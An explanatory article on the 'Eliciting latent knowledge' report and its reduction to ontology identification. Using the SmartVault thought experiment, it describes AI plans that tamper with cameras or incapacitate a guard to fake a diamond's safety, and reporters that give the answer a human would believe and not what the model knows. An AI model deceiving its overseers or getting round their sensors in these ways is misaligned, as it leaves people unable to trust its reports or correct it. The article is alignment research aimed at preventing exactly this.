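# The reduction of eliciting latent knowledge to ontology identification

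## The vault, the predictor and the two kinds of reporter

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including things its trainers cannot check. It belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. The standard account is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on the theory of alignment.

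The report repeatedly proposes a way of training the AI, finds a case in which it would fail, and moves on. Along the way it narrows its focus to ontology identification, the problem of working out how the concepts inside a predictive model correspond to human concepts. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, described this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. Whether ontology identification is easier than ELK, or even a different problem, depends on exactly what ELK requires, which the report explains through a story about a diamond.

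### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a diamond. It has cameras and other sensors, and many actuators, such as doors, locks and traps, that a computer can move. The right combination of movements can stop even a very sophisticated thief, but the owner does not know which combinations work and so trains an AI system to find them.

The predictor, a machine-learning model at the core of this system, takes in the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. It outputs a video forecasting what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People watch these videos and rate how good the outcome looks, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then considers many action sequences and selects the one whose video gets the highest rating.

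A person can follow some of these sequences, such as closing a door and opening a trapdoor under the thief, but many are far too complicated. People do not need to follow them because they judge only the forecast outcome, so the vault can carry out plans that no human guard would have thought of.

The danger has the same source. The rating depends only on the video. Some action sequences keep the diamond on its pedestal, while others swap it for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the lens, and the resulting videos look equally good. The search procedure ranks plans by this rating, so a plan that fakes the diamond's safety can rank as high as one that protects it, or higher, without any malice. Christiano told a version of this story earlier, in the essay *My research methodology* (2021), where he noted that a fiction staged for the cameras can look much better than any future that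 is actually achievable.

The owner could install more cameras, some of them watching the others, or send a guard to look. Christiano and colleagues think these precautions are sensible but don't want to rely on them, because a clever enough plan may defeat all the sensors at once. A guard is one more sensor, since in the worst case the vault's AI incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report. They also dislike a situation in which the owner keeps buying sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system. Another option is not to build systems that choose plans that humans can't understand, but if such systems turn out to work very well, somebody will have a strong incentive to build one.

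### What the predictor "knows"

The remaining option is to ask the AI whether the video shows what is really happening. That makes sense only if the AI has the answer, and the argument that it does rests on cases like the following. Suppose a plan puts a screen in front of the lens, and the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing an untouched diamond. The footage now depends on the picture on the screen instead of the room. A predictor that consistently gets such cases right must keep track of the screen somewhere in its computation. Otherwise it would forecast an empty pedestal as soon as the thief left with the diamond.

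Christiano and colleagues do not define what it means for the predictor to "know" about the tampering, and they expect no formal definition until somebody solves the problem. Instead, they list signs of knowledge. The fact concerns the outside world and has observable effects that people roughly understand. Some feature of the model's internal computation is correlated with that fact, and this correlation explains why the model's output is accurate, both in general and in the particular case at hand. The question is about the camera and the diamond, not about whether the AI is "lying" or what it is trying to do.

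Human judgement has to decide whether the signs are present, which is a weak foundation for a research problem. This is less of a problem at this stage, because hardly anyone would dispute the judgement in the cases that follow. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal alternative. It represents an AI's beliefs as a causal model of its environment and calls an answer honest if it names the value that this model makes most probable, given what the AI has observed. ELK asks for honest answers, which can still be false when the AI is wrong about the world.

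### A reporter trained on easy questions

To ask the predictor questions, the owner attaches a second output part to it, called the reporter. Both output parts use the same internal computation, which predicts what will happen. The original part turns the result into a video, while the reporter uses it to answer questions in human language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

Training a reporter requires correct answers, which people can't reliably supply for complicated plans. Christiano and colleagues therefore begin with the strategy that most people would try first. A weak AI operates the vault, so its human trainers can tell from the actions and the video exactly what happened. It occasionally tampers with a camera, but so clumsily that everybody notices. The trainers write down the correct answers and train the reporter to match them using gradient descent, the standard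 procedure that adjusts a model's numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. The hope is that a reporter with a perfect record on easy questions will also answer honestly on hard ones. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already had to work out the situation, and the most natural way to answer questions about it may be to put that understanding into words.

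To test the hope, they needed a definite picture of how the predictor works inside, and they chose a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a graph of variables, with arrows showing which variables depend on which. In a small net about a burglar alarm, arrows might run from "burglar enters" and "battery is flat" to "alarm rings", and a table at "alarm rings" would give the probability of ringing for every combination of burglar and battery. Multiplying the matching entry from each table gives the probability of any complete state of affairs. Inference means fixing the variables whose values are known and recomputing the probabilities of the rest. For example, learning that a burglar entered and the alarm didn't ring makes a flat battery much more probable. Generating random scenarios from a net is easy, but inference can be extremely hard because it amounts to finding the explanations that fit the evidence.

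In this picture, the predictor's Bayes net has one variable for the first part of the video, one for the actions and one for the second part of the video, with a great many others in between for what happens in and around the building. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, infers the probabilities of everything else, and reads off the second part of the video. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adopts much the same picture, in which the model has hidden internal states that correspond to aspects of the world and deduces the most likely observations from them. In the ARC report, people also have a Bayes net in their heads. They watch both parts of the video, read the list of actions, infer what must have happened, and use that to answer questions.

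No real neural network is as tidy as a Bayes net, as *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* admits. It argues that a strategy meant to work whatever training produces must also work if training produces a Bayes net, which is logically possible. It also guesses that real networks do something similar to inference in a Bayes net at least some of the time. In *My research methodology*, Christiano answered the same objection differently. He had seen no alignment technique that relies on a model's messiness, so he doubted that a technique that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complicated reasoning. The logical argument is enough to justify the test case, while the other two are predictions about networks that evidence could overturn.

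### The direct translator and the human simulator

In the report's example, a person has a variable "where is the diamond?" with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has one variable for each point (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. Translating the predictor's variables into the person's is straightforward here. One searches the points for the diamond, checks which of the person's options covers its position, and sets the person's variable to that option.

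A reporter that works this way is a direct translator. For each human variable, it has a function that computes the value from the predictor's variables, and it uses the results to answer questions. Christiano and colleagues have no general recipe for these functions and no proof that they always exist. In examples like this one the right function is obvious, which is enough for now. The harder situation, in which the two sets of variables do not correspond in any simple way, is called ontology mismatch.

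The human simulator is the undesired reporter. It uses only the first part of the video, the actions and the predictor's forecast of the second part, infers what a person would infer from them, and gives the answer that person would give. It therefore sets the human variables to what a person would believe after watching the video, whereas the direct translator sets them to what a person ought to believe given everything the predictor has inferred.

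Both can be written as short formulas. Let *w* stand for a possible course of events and P(*w*) for the probability that the predictor gives it. Let *h*(*w*) be the probability that a person would give to "the diamond is in the vault" after seeing the actions and the video that *w* produces. Then the two reporters compute the probability that the diamond is in the vault as follows:

- direct translator: the sum of P(*w*) over all *w* in which the diamond is in the vault;
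- human simulator: the sum of P(*w*) × *h*(*w*) over all *w*.

These adapt two small programs from an appendix to the report. The appendix replaces the vault with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor there models every cell. The human observers see only how many cells are alive in blocks of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects that stand still, flicker or travel. When asked about an object, the direct translator looks for the corresponding pattern of cells, while the human simulator works out the counts and applies human reasoning about objects to them.

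An invented example shows how the two kinds of reporter can differ. The trainers collect 1,000 easy cases. In 600 of them the diamond plainly stays where it is, and in the other 400 a thief carries it off. Then the full-strength system evaluates a new plan, in which a thief sets up a screen with a picture of the diamond between two frames of the video. The predictor assigns a 98% probability to "the diamond is gone" and 2% to "the thief fails and the diamond is still there". The camera would record the same video either way, and a person who watched it would assign only 1% to "the diamond is gone".

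The direct translator adds the probabilities of the courses of events in which the diamond is in the vault and gets 0.02. The human simulator gets 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.99. The predictor's 98% doesn't affect this result, because the simulator uses the predictor's work only to obtain the video, which is the same in both cases.

| Case | Predictor: "gone" | Person watching: "gone" | Direct translator: "Is it there?" | Human simulator: "Is it there?" | Trainers' label |
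|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 easy cases, diamond stays | 1% | 1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 400 easy cases, open theft | 99% | 99% | No | No | No |
| New case, theft behind a screen | 98% | 1% | No | Yes | None |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, on a contest for solutions to the problem, gives the same kind of comparison without numbers. Two worlds produce identical video, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second.

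Gradient descent learns from errors on labelled cases. Neither reporter has made any in 1,000 cases, so their scores are equal, and another million easy cases would leave them equal. Adding the new case to the data would penalise the direct translator for answering honestly, because the person labelling the case has only the video and a list of actions too complicated to follow, and will write "yes". The human simulator would then match 1,001 of the 1,001 labels and the direct translator 1,000. If the trainers score probabilities with the usual penalty, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the recorded answer, the translator's penalty on this case is about 3.9 and the simulator's is about 0.01.

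Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that any human mistake in the labels favours the human simulator, but they set this problem aside. They see several promising ways to prevent mistakes, such as penalising an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, or training an AI critic to point out how the person might have erred. More importantly, even perfect labels would leave the two reporters tied. They argue only that nothing in the baseline strategy prevents training from producing the human simulator. If training did produce it, the owner would face the original problem again, because the reporter would say all is well despite the screen and the search procedure would still favour plans that use such tricks.

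Friedl and colleagues have since turned this argument into a theorem. Their "evaluation simulator" is an AI that gives whatever answer its evaluator, human or not, would believe. They consider training strategies that are indifferent among all AIs that perform optimally in training. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make one in some situation outside it, such a strategy may produce the evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and they follow a pattern that an AI can learn, every sufficiently capable AI is an evaluation simulator. In one of their examples, a model learns from an engineer's labels to tell correct code from faulty code. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict either whether code is correct or how the engineer would label it, and these differ only for code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer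 to see.

The theorem shows what can happen but does not estimate how often it would. It also does not rule out strategies that choose among reporters by looking at how they work inside. It is relevant to ontology identification because it assumes, for convenience, that the AI and its developers share the same set of variables. The tie between the honest reporter and the simulator therefore arises even when there are no foreign concepts to translate.

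*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) extends the distinction from the vault to large language models. It proposes training them under many grades of oversight, so that anyone using a model can draw on what it has learned about an ideal evaluator.

### Builder and breaker

The argument against the baseline strategy was one round of a game that ARC uses as its research method. A "builder" argues that a solution is possible, and a "breaker" argues against it.

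1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, meaning a way the world could be, in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy ought to produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead.
5. The builder may object that the case is implausible, and may demand more and more detail in the hope of exposing a contradiction.

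If the objection succeeds, the breaker has to find another case; otherwise, the builder has to find another strategy. The game ends well if it produces either a strategy that nobody can break on paper and that is ready for experiments, or a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and casts doubt on whether ELK is possible.

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes the rules as allowing any counterexample, however unlikely, as long as it is coherent. In *My research methodology*, Christiano proposes an AI that forecasts events by simulating the world at the level of atoms, then withdraws the example because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. He replaces it with an AI that reasons more coarsely but still in terms strange to people, which avoids the objection. The breaker also leaves out silly reporters, such as one that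 is always right until 2022 and answers "banana" from then on, because ordinary training practice would probably weed them out. The human simulator comes from the breaker's most general move, which is to assume that the model does exactly what earns the best score in training and look for the harm in that. ARC described this move in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the call for entries to its contest.

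To win a round, the breaker must show that the trained model gave a bad answer despite knowing better. Christiano and colleagues divide this into three claims.

- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs has clearly stolen it. If someone exchanges its carbon atoms one at a time over many years, people may reasonably disagree, and the breaker may not use the case.
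- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The best evidence is a model that correctly forecasts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

The theft behind the screen meets all three conditions, provided that the predictor has learned what people mean by "still there". Restricting the problem to such plain questions, which ARC calls narrow elicitation, makes it cleaner and makes the breaker's job harder.

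The builder's solution must also be competitive, which means that it may use only slightly more computation than training the same AI without the safety measure. The report's formal statement compares it with an "unaligned benchmark", which here is the predictor trained only to forecast well. The version with a reporter must take a similar amount of computation to train, run in similar time, and forecast about as well when nobody is asking it questions. Otherwise, people who care less about safety will build the benchmark and outcompete those who build the version with a reporter.

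This excludes some natural ideas. In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one reader suggested rewarding the predictor during training for using concepts that people share. Another replied that the best forecasts may come from concepts people do not share, so anyone who dropped this requirement would get a better predictor. The same commenter allowed that the idea might still work in practice if little accuracy were lost and developers coordinated, but ARC was not looking for that kind of solution. In a further comment, a reader asked whether ELK without the limit on resources already counts as solved, since the report's case against using AI assistants to improve human understanding depends on the resources those assistants would need.

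ARC judges strategies by their worst case because it fears that a method that works for AI at about the human level, such as one that depends on people outwitting the AI, will break down soon afterwards, perhaps with little warning and too little time to devise another. It is also quicker to think of one way a strategy could fail than to find out how it behaves in real systems. ARC grants in its call for entries that the situations it worries about may never come up in practice. It also acknowledges on its website that the approach may completely miss strategies that exploit some structure of realistic models.

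## Why better training data was not enough

The direct translator and the human simulator score equally well in training because every label comes from a person who saw only the video and the actions. Training would favor the direct translator if the data included cases where such a person couldn't tell what had happened but the trainers knew the truth some other way. In those cases, the human simulator would give the viewer's wrong answer and be penalized. Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to obtain such cases. They let a person plan the tampering, then gave that person AI assistants, and finally let people replace their model of the world with a better one.

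### A person plans the tampering

In the simplest version, a trusted person operates the vault by hand and tries to fool other people who are watching. The operator, rather than the watchers, writes the labels, because someone who has hacked the camera knows that its picture is false, however convincing it looks.

The operator has an easier task than a watcher, because the operator finds an idea and chooses actions to carry it out, while a watcher has to work backwards from the actions to the idea. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software vulnerabilities, any of which a person could find by looking for it. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. A watcher thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and decides that the camera is working properly. If the watcher's three ideas are drawn at random from the hundred,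 they include the operator's choice only 3% of the time. The gap is far wider with encryption, because an operator can encrypt a sentence in a moment, but an equally clever watcher would need an exponentially long time to recover it.

A reporter that imitates the watcher now makes an error whenever the watcher overlooks the operator's idea. The direct translator makes fewer errors, but it still makes some, because an operator will occasionally think of a trick that fools the predictor too, and the translator then repeats the predictor's mistake.

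The breaker answers with a more thorough simulator. The operator planned everything in human concepts, so a watcher could have followed the plan if the operator had explained it. A reporter that still reasons only in human concepts, but checks all hundred vulnerabilities, would find number 9 and give the right label. Perfect inference would take impossibly long, so Christiano and colleagues settle for a reporter that makes the best inference it can from the actions and the predicted video. They argue that this is enough, because a predictor that correctly forecasts a normal picture from a hacked camera must have identified the vulnerability, and a reporter that reasons equally well should identify it too. The thorough simulator therefore gives wrong answers only when the predictor has missed the tampering, and in those cases the direct translator is wrong too.

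The two reporters give different answers once the full-strength AI runs the vault. Suppose its plan relies on a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. If nobody understands the physics, people can check every vulnerability they think of and still miss this one. The thorough simulator then reports that the diamond is safe, although the predictor has inferred that it is gone.

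A reporter trained on operators' labels may not treat whoever chose the actions as having understood them. Christiano and colleagues argue that a human operator who entered this sequence would probably have hit on it by luck and would be as surprised by the result as any watcher, so a reporter that predicts the operator's answer would predict the answer of somebody who noticed nothing. They concede that luck is a poor explanation for such an improbable sequence. But the reporter's training included nothing so improbable, so it may well generalise in this way. The best explanation could also be worse, for example that somebody has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI is now making the decisions.

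This counterexample depends on two assumptions. The first is that some useful tricks lie entirely outside human concepts, which is easy to accept for an AI much more capable than people. The second is that the reporter is about as good as the predictor at spotting the tricks that people could understand. The second assumption is less secure, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they skipped some subtleties about how much computation the inference takes.

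The argument also assumes that all people share one Bayes net. In practice, people know different things, and trainers could have each person label the cases they understand. The thorough simulator would then have to reason with their combined knowledge, but that knowledge would still not cover the transistor attack.

### AI assistants extend what people understand

If nobody knows about the transistors, people could try to learn about them. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean anything people do to understand the world better, from reading a book to running an experiment. Ordinary science may be too slow to keep up with an AI that learns very quickly, so AI assistants would do much of the research. The operator could then use the new knowledge to plan tampering and label the results correctly.

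The assistants might also be misaligned, and researchers have proposed several ways to prevent this. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges which has the better case. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard question among AI assistants and combines their answers, which are then used to train a more capable assistant for the next round. Both methods break a task into smaller and smaller parts until a person can check each part directly.

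Neither proposal is complete, and there may be no safe way to train such assistants. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless assume that the methods work, so that the assistants do science as well as their abilities and resources allow and describe the results honestly. Christiano had spent some time looking for obstacles to debate and amplification, and he thought the most severe ones would arise even in this optimistic case.

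With such help, the operator can carry out the transistor attack and record what happened. The thorough simulator still reasons in the old human concepts, so it gets this case wrong and loses its perfect score.

The next counterexample is about computation. People improve their beliefs by weighing arguments and testing hypotheses, and these steps don't correspond directly to steps of gradient descent. Either process might take less computation to acquire a given piece of knowledge. If gradient descent takes much less for some of the predictor's knowledge, then training assistants that could teach people all of it might take far more computation than training the predictor did, which would make the strategy uncompetitive.

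AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, illustrates how this could happen. Christiano and colleagues find it very plausible that training a more powerful successor would cost much less than training a model that could also explain to people why a given protein has its shape. In that case, the best way to study biology might be to train large networks on biological data, and people might understand nothing about these networks except that their predictions are accurate.

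Prediction can come before understanding. Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a world that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics, and that trains a model on a few hundred days of observations to predict how the planets move across the sky. The example doesn't show that understanding has to remain difficult, since Newton's laws are short and people found them without computers. Christiano and colleagues think that if an AI's advantage lay in a deeper theory of physics, science would be unusually likely to outperform gradient descent. Protein folding suits their purpose better, because an accurate predictor might rely on many small regularities with no short theory behind them.

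The new bad reporter makes the best inference it can in the best model that people could have reached within the budget. Suppose that training the predictor takes 100 units of computation and that the safety measure may add 5. Five units of assisted science are enough to teach people about the transistors, but not about another effect that would take 500. The operator never uses the other effect, because nobody knows about it. All the labels are correct and the bad reporter matches them, but it gives no warning when the vault's AI chooses a plan that exploits the unknown effect.

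### People adopt the best model a search can find

If gradient descent is good at finding knowledge, people could use it to improve their own beliefs. Imitative generalization is a proposal for doing this, which Christiano and colleagues outline as follows.

1. Define a space of possible changes to the human Bayes net.
2. Train a model to forecast what a person with AI assistants would predict after accepting any given change.
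3. Search the space for the change that leads to the best predictions.

The search also penalises changes that people find improbable. With *z* for a proposed change, one can write the quantity to be maximised as

score(*z*) = log P(*z*) + the sum, over all recordings, of log P(second part of the video | first part, actions, *z*).

P(*z*) is the probability that people assign to the change itself. The other probabilities are those they would assign to what the camera recorded if they accepted the change. People could not consider millions of candidates themselves, so the search uses a model trained to imitate them.

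The following invented example uses 100 recordings and natural logarithms. In some recordings, the camera fails after the computer repeatedly accesses one memory location, which can corrupt neighbouring locations.

| Proposed change | Probability people give it | Probability of each recording | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | about 1 | 0.6 | 0 − 51.1 = −51.1 |
| Repeated access corrupts nearby memory | 0.001 | 0.9 | −6.9 − 10.5 = −17.4 |
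| A list of what happened in each recording | 10⁻³⁰ | 1 | −69.1 − 0 = −69.1 |

The method selects the claim about memory, although people find it surprising, because it makes the recordings much easier to predict. It rejects the list, which fits the recordings perfectly but would be no help with a new one, because the list has a low initial probability. The method thus tries to combine the efficiency of gradient descent with human judgement about what is plausible.

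A person would then use the winning model to operate the vault and label the results. AI assistants would probably have to help, since the change could be too large for anyone to absorb alone. The search gets as much computation as training the unaligned predictor would have needed. If it works, people obtain the best model that this much computation can find, whether or not science could have found it. They can then plan attacks that use the effect nobody had studied, and a reporter confined to the results of science gives wrong answers about those attacks.

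Christiano and colleagues regard imitative generalization as even more speculative than debate and amplification. They again suppose that the technical difficulties can be overcome, and again find an obstacle. This one is ontology mismatch, which appears here for the first time in their argument.

The search is meant to add to the human model, or correct parts of it, without disturbing the concepts that people need for answering questions. People would learn how transistors behave, say, and go on thinking about diamonds and robbers as before. But the score depends only on how well a model predicts what the camera shows and how plausible people find it. In the worst case, the model with the best score has no variable for "diamond" or "robber". Or it may keep a variable with the familiar name but change what it stands for, which is at least as bad, and worse if nobody notices. Somebody using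 such a model could predict the video extremely well and still be unable to say whether the diamond is in the vault. The only reliable labels would be about what the cameras show, which the trainers already had.

The penalty for implausible changes gives less protection than it seems to, because it applies only once, while better predictions improve the score with every recording. The example could also include a model in wholly unfamiliar terms, to which people give a probability of only 10⁻³⁰⁰, but which assigns 0.95 to each recording while the claim about memory assigns 0.9. On 100 recordings the unfamiliar model scores about −696, far below its rival, but it overtakes that rival after about 12,650 recordings. It wins in the end only if no model in familiar concepts can predict equally well. This counterexample assumes that none can, but the argument does not show that this is true of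 real predictors.

Trainers could forbid changes that remove familiar concepts, but in the worst case this would reduce accuracy and make the strategy uncompetitive. People might need gradient descent only for narrow, self-contained subjects such as transistors, and be able to fit the results into their ordinary picture of the world. Christiano and colleagues do not rely on this possibility, or on extra cameras, because they want a method for the case in which AI systems quickly build broad, useful and incomprehensible models and somebody has an economic incentive to use them.

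### How much the elimination establishes

Under every strategy, a reporter could learn to imitate the judgement of whoever writes the labels. Friedl and colleagues' theorem covers any evaluator, so it applies to an operator, with or without assistants, as well as to a person watching a video.

Better tools can help evaluators by turning some hidden facts into observable ones, which developers can then use as feedback. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers first inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle observed it through a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree. Friedl and colleagues doubt that every fact of interest will ever become observable. Sometimes the evaluator also has the data but can't interpret them. In another of their examples, a person receives the same laser measurements as a drone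 but cannot read shapes and distances from them. Better understanding, which the AI assistants are meant to provide, would help this person more than additional sensors would.

The theorem requires at least one situation in which the evaluator would be wrong, but it does not show that a well-assisted operator would ever face one. The argument that better training data is not enough therefore also depends on the claim that gradient descent can acquire some knowledge more efficiently than science can. Christiano and colleagues claim only that this is plausible.

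Christiano and colleagues point out that a builder could undermine the counterexample with a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can learn, with similar resources. Their rules would allow this argument, but they don't see how to make it. They also don't see how to catch a breaker in a contradiction if the breaker answers "no" every time the builder asks whether people could learn a particular thing in a particular way. The builder has a much harder job under these rules, because the builder needs a general result about learning and the breaker needs only a consistent story. The breaker won because no such general result was available in 2021, so the win is weak evidence about how often the problem would occur in practice.

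A builder might make the weaker claim that people could learn nearly everything the predictor knows. That would be valuable, but the vault's search procedure makes even small gaps in their knowledge dangerous, because a plan that exploits a gap can look as good as one that protects the diamond. If one plan in a million uses an effect that nobody understands, a search through ten million plans will find about ten such plans.

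The generous assumptions about debate and amplification strengthen the case against this strategy in one respect. The assisted operator fails even with honest and competent assistants, so better-behaved assistants would not repair the strategy. But because the argument assumes honest assistants of this kind, it provides no evidence that they are possible.

A reader who had entered the ELK contest objected to ARC's standard in a review posted under its announcement of the work. The reader found it strange that one counterexample could rule out a proposal, and would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of misalignment. The reader also asked for scenarios of medium difficulty, and wondered what ARC would do if it expected human-level AI within two years and still had no solution that worked in the worst case.

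In the report's appendix on practical measures, Christiano and colleagues describe what they would do if they were given a powerful AI with very little time to prepare. They would push debate, amplification and related techniques as far as they could. They would collect labels from people who are likely to make different mistakes, and have some of the data prepared with extreme care. They would also train some reporters on data withheld from the predictor, so that the predictor could not reliably infer what the human evaluators could detect. They think deliberately tricky cases, combined with better human understanding, may have a good chance of catching many bad reporters. Better data did not provide a guarantee for every possible predictor, but they would still use it as a precaution with a real one.

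Researchers have continued to try to solve the problem through the training data. The method in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tells the model which grade of oversight applies to each training example, and it could work if the model extends the pattern to an ideal evaluator in the intended way. In the worst case, it has the same problem as the assisted operator, because none of the examples comes from an ideal evaluator. A model could fit them all by taking "ideal" to mean "the best that well-assisted people can manage".

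### Inspecting the finished model

Christiano and colleagues' argument is about what people could discover by doing science with limited resources, so they do not conclude that ELK is impossible. Once gradient descent has produced a model, people no longer have to discover it and can instead inspect it, run it, and see how each part contributes to the forecast.

The report compares this to receiving a gift from aliens who are simulating our universe. The aliens hand over the simulation's code, enough computing power to run it, and the program that turns its internal state into video, so that people can watch themselves walking and talking. Working out the simulation's rules from inside might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code, people could follow the simulation step by step and compare its variables with the familiar events on the screen. Once they found the true correspondence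 between the two, it might be obviously right and "click into place". Christiano and colleagues suggest that finding it could perhaps take only a few years.

The comparison is most persuasive for a predictor that simulates the world in detail, because every diamond and every robber is then somewhere in the code. A predictor that uses shortcuts to predict the video might represent them in a much more scattered way, which could make the correspondence harder to recognise. Still, the argument that gradient descent finds good models faster than science does applies only to finding a model, not to understanding one that already exists.

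If people could recognise the right correspondence, they could define a training signal for the reporter. Christiano and colleagues wanted a description of how people would tell that a correspondence is correct, for any Bayes net or other model that the breaker might propose, and not just the hope that people would know it when they saw it. The procedure could be far too slow to use in practice, as long as a team of people, or a large debate among AI assistants, could complete it given enough time. The researchers had no such description, and in that sense they considered themselves back at "square one", because even with a model that makes excellent predictions, an ordinary search for a reporter might still produce a human simulator.

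## What ARC means by ontology identification

The remaining task, matching a finished model's variables to human concepts, is ontology identification. Christiano and colleagues define it as the special case of ELK in which the trained model performs "inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human model", so the main challenge is working out the correspondence.

Inference here includes deduction in formal logic as well as inference in Bayes nets. An earlier version of the ARC report discussed more examples, none of which seemed to change the analysis. The definition excludes predictors that train new models or search for plans of their own while they run, which ARC treats as a separate difficulty called learned optimization.

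Christiano and colleagues have no precise definition of "corresponds in some way". Their intuition is that both models predict well because each matches reality. A correct translation would then go from the predictor's variables to reality, and from reality to the person's variables. This explains what would make a translation correct, but it doesn't provide a test, because people have access to reality only through their sensors and their own model of the world.

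### How the two models can differ

The best-known kind of mismatch comes from a deeper theory of physics. People might think in terms of solid objects and fluids while the AI's model contains only atoms, or use today's particle physics while the AI's model describes vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues find this useful for generating simple examples but think it is unlikely to happen. If it did, they would expect the correct translation to be relatively easy to pick out. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, also suggests that trouble would come from elsewhere first, since an AI would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics.

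A mismatch can also arise when the AI works at a higher level than people do. It might make long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles of sociology that never refer to what any individual believes or wants. Those principles would still have consequences for individuals, and the AI ought to be good at predicting what a given person will say. The risk is that a reporter asked about somebody's beliefs could use that ability to predict what a human observer would answer, without translating the principles into facts about that person.

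Christiano and colleagues are by far most worried about a messy mismatch, in which the predictor's variables are neither the small parts of familiar things nor generalisations about them. People might not even recognise these variables as concepts. Rules about how to think could be so entangled with beliefs about the world that neither makes sense alone, or the predictor could rely on a huge web of correlations that captures real regularities but isn't organised into levels.

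These descriptions are necessarily vague, so the ARC report uses large language models as an example. In 2021, researchers who looked inside such models recognised some structures and computations but could not understand many others. Christiano and colleagues considered it plausible that the models used mostly human concepts that nobody had located yet, but also plausible that some of their computation had no short explanation and would become harder to understand as the models surpassed people. They thought that nobody knew enough to rely on the first, more optimistic possibility.

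ARC's worked examples, however, are mostly of the kind ARC thinks unlikely. The predictor that records what occupies each point in space and the one that tracks every cell in the Game of Life both work at a lower level than people do, and in both the correct translation is obvious. This suits the breaker, since failing on one clean example is enough to rule out a strategy. But these examples are an easier test than the one ARC cares about most. Christiano and colleagues planned to solve the clean examples before turning to ones in which it is unclear even what the reporter should do.

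### From an agent's goals to plain questions

The problem is older than ELK and began as a question about goals. The first account that ARC knows of is de Blanc (2011), *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. It describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which the agent's model defines by the movement of atoms. If a quantum model replaces this one, atoms are no longer basic and may not appear at all, in which case the agent's goal refers to nothing in the new model.

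De Blanc proposed translating the states of the new model into states of the old one and applying the old goal to the result. Let *U* give the value of each old state, and let φ assign to each new state a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is then the average of *U* over that distribution. A program searches for φ together with a second map, from old states to new ones, so that each model can approximate the other. For example, if we translate a new state into the old model, use that model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back, we should get something close to the new model's own prediction. The two models should also agree on what the agent will observe.

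In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four positions, then learns that it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The best map from ten runs of the search matched each end with the same end of the old corridor. It matched new positions 2 and 4 with old positions 2 and 3, and divided the new middle position about equally between those two old positions. Under this map, only the right-hand end has any value, which is what most people would expect.

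Christiano and colleagues think this method would fail on the diamond. Suppose a thief has taken it and left a screen in front of the camera. If the map translates this state as "the diamond is in the vault", the human model will still predict exactly what the camera shows. A search for the best agreement between the two models will therefore select that translation over the true one. The objection relies on ARC's worst-case standard, which de Blanc never claimed to meet. He calls his method ad hoc and says the paper is meant to open the subject.

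The term "ontology identification" and a general statement of the problem appear in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of AI alignment. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to find the ontology of a given set of goals inside a given world model, and which kinds of world model make this possible. In their example, somebody wants to rate an AI by how much diamond it leaves in the world. The rating defines diamond by its atomic structure, but the world model is an arbitrary computer program, and nobody knows which parts of it represent atoms.

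Arbital shows how badly a hand-written answer could go wrong. It describes an agent with unlimited computing power that can consider only universes made of classical atoms, and whose goal is to maximise the number of carbon atoms bonded to four others, as in diamond. Experiments then reveal quantum physics. The agent's simplest available explanation is that an enormous computer built of classical atoms is simulating the quantum world and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer rather than in ours.

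An unsigned comment under the entry objects that the goal of making diamonds is misleadingly simple, because it tempts people to write down a model of the world by hand, which everyone agrees is hopeless for real goals. The commenter argues that an AI that had learned what "programmer" means from experience could keep using the same method of learning after a change in its physics. ARC's version of the problem avoids this objection because the reporter learns its concepts from labelled examples, though learning from examples also makes the human simulator possible.

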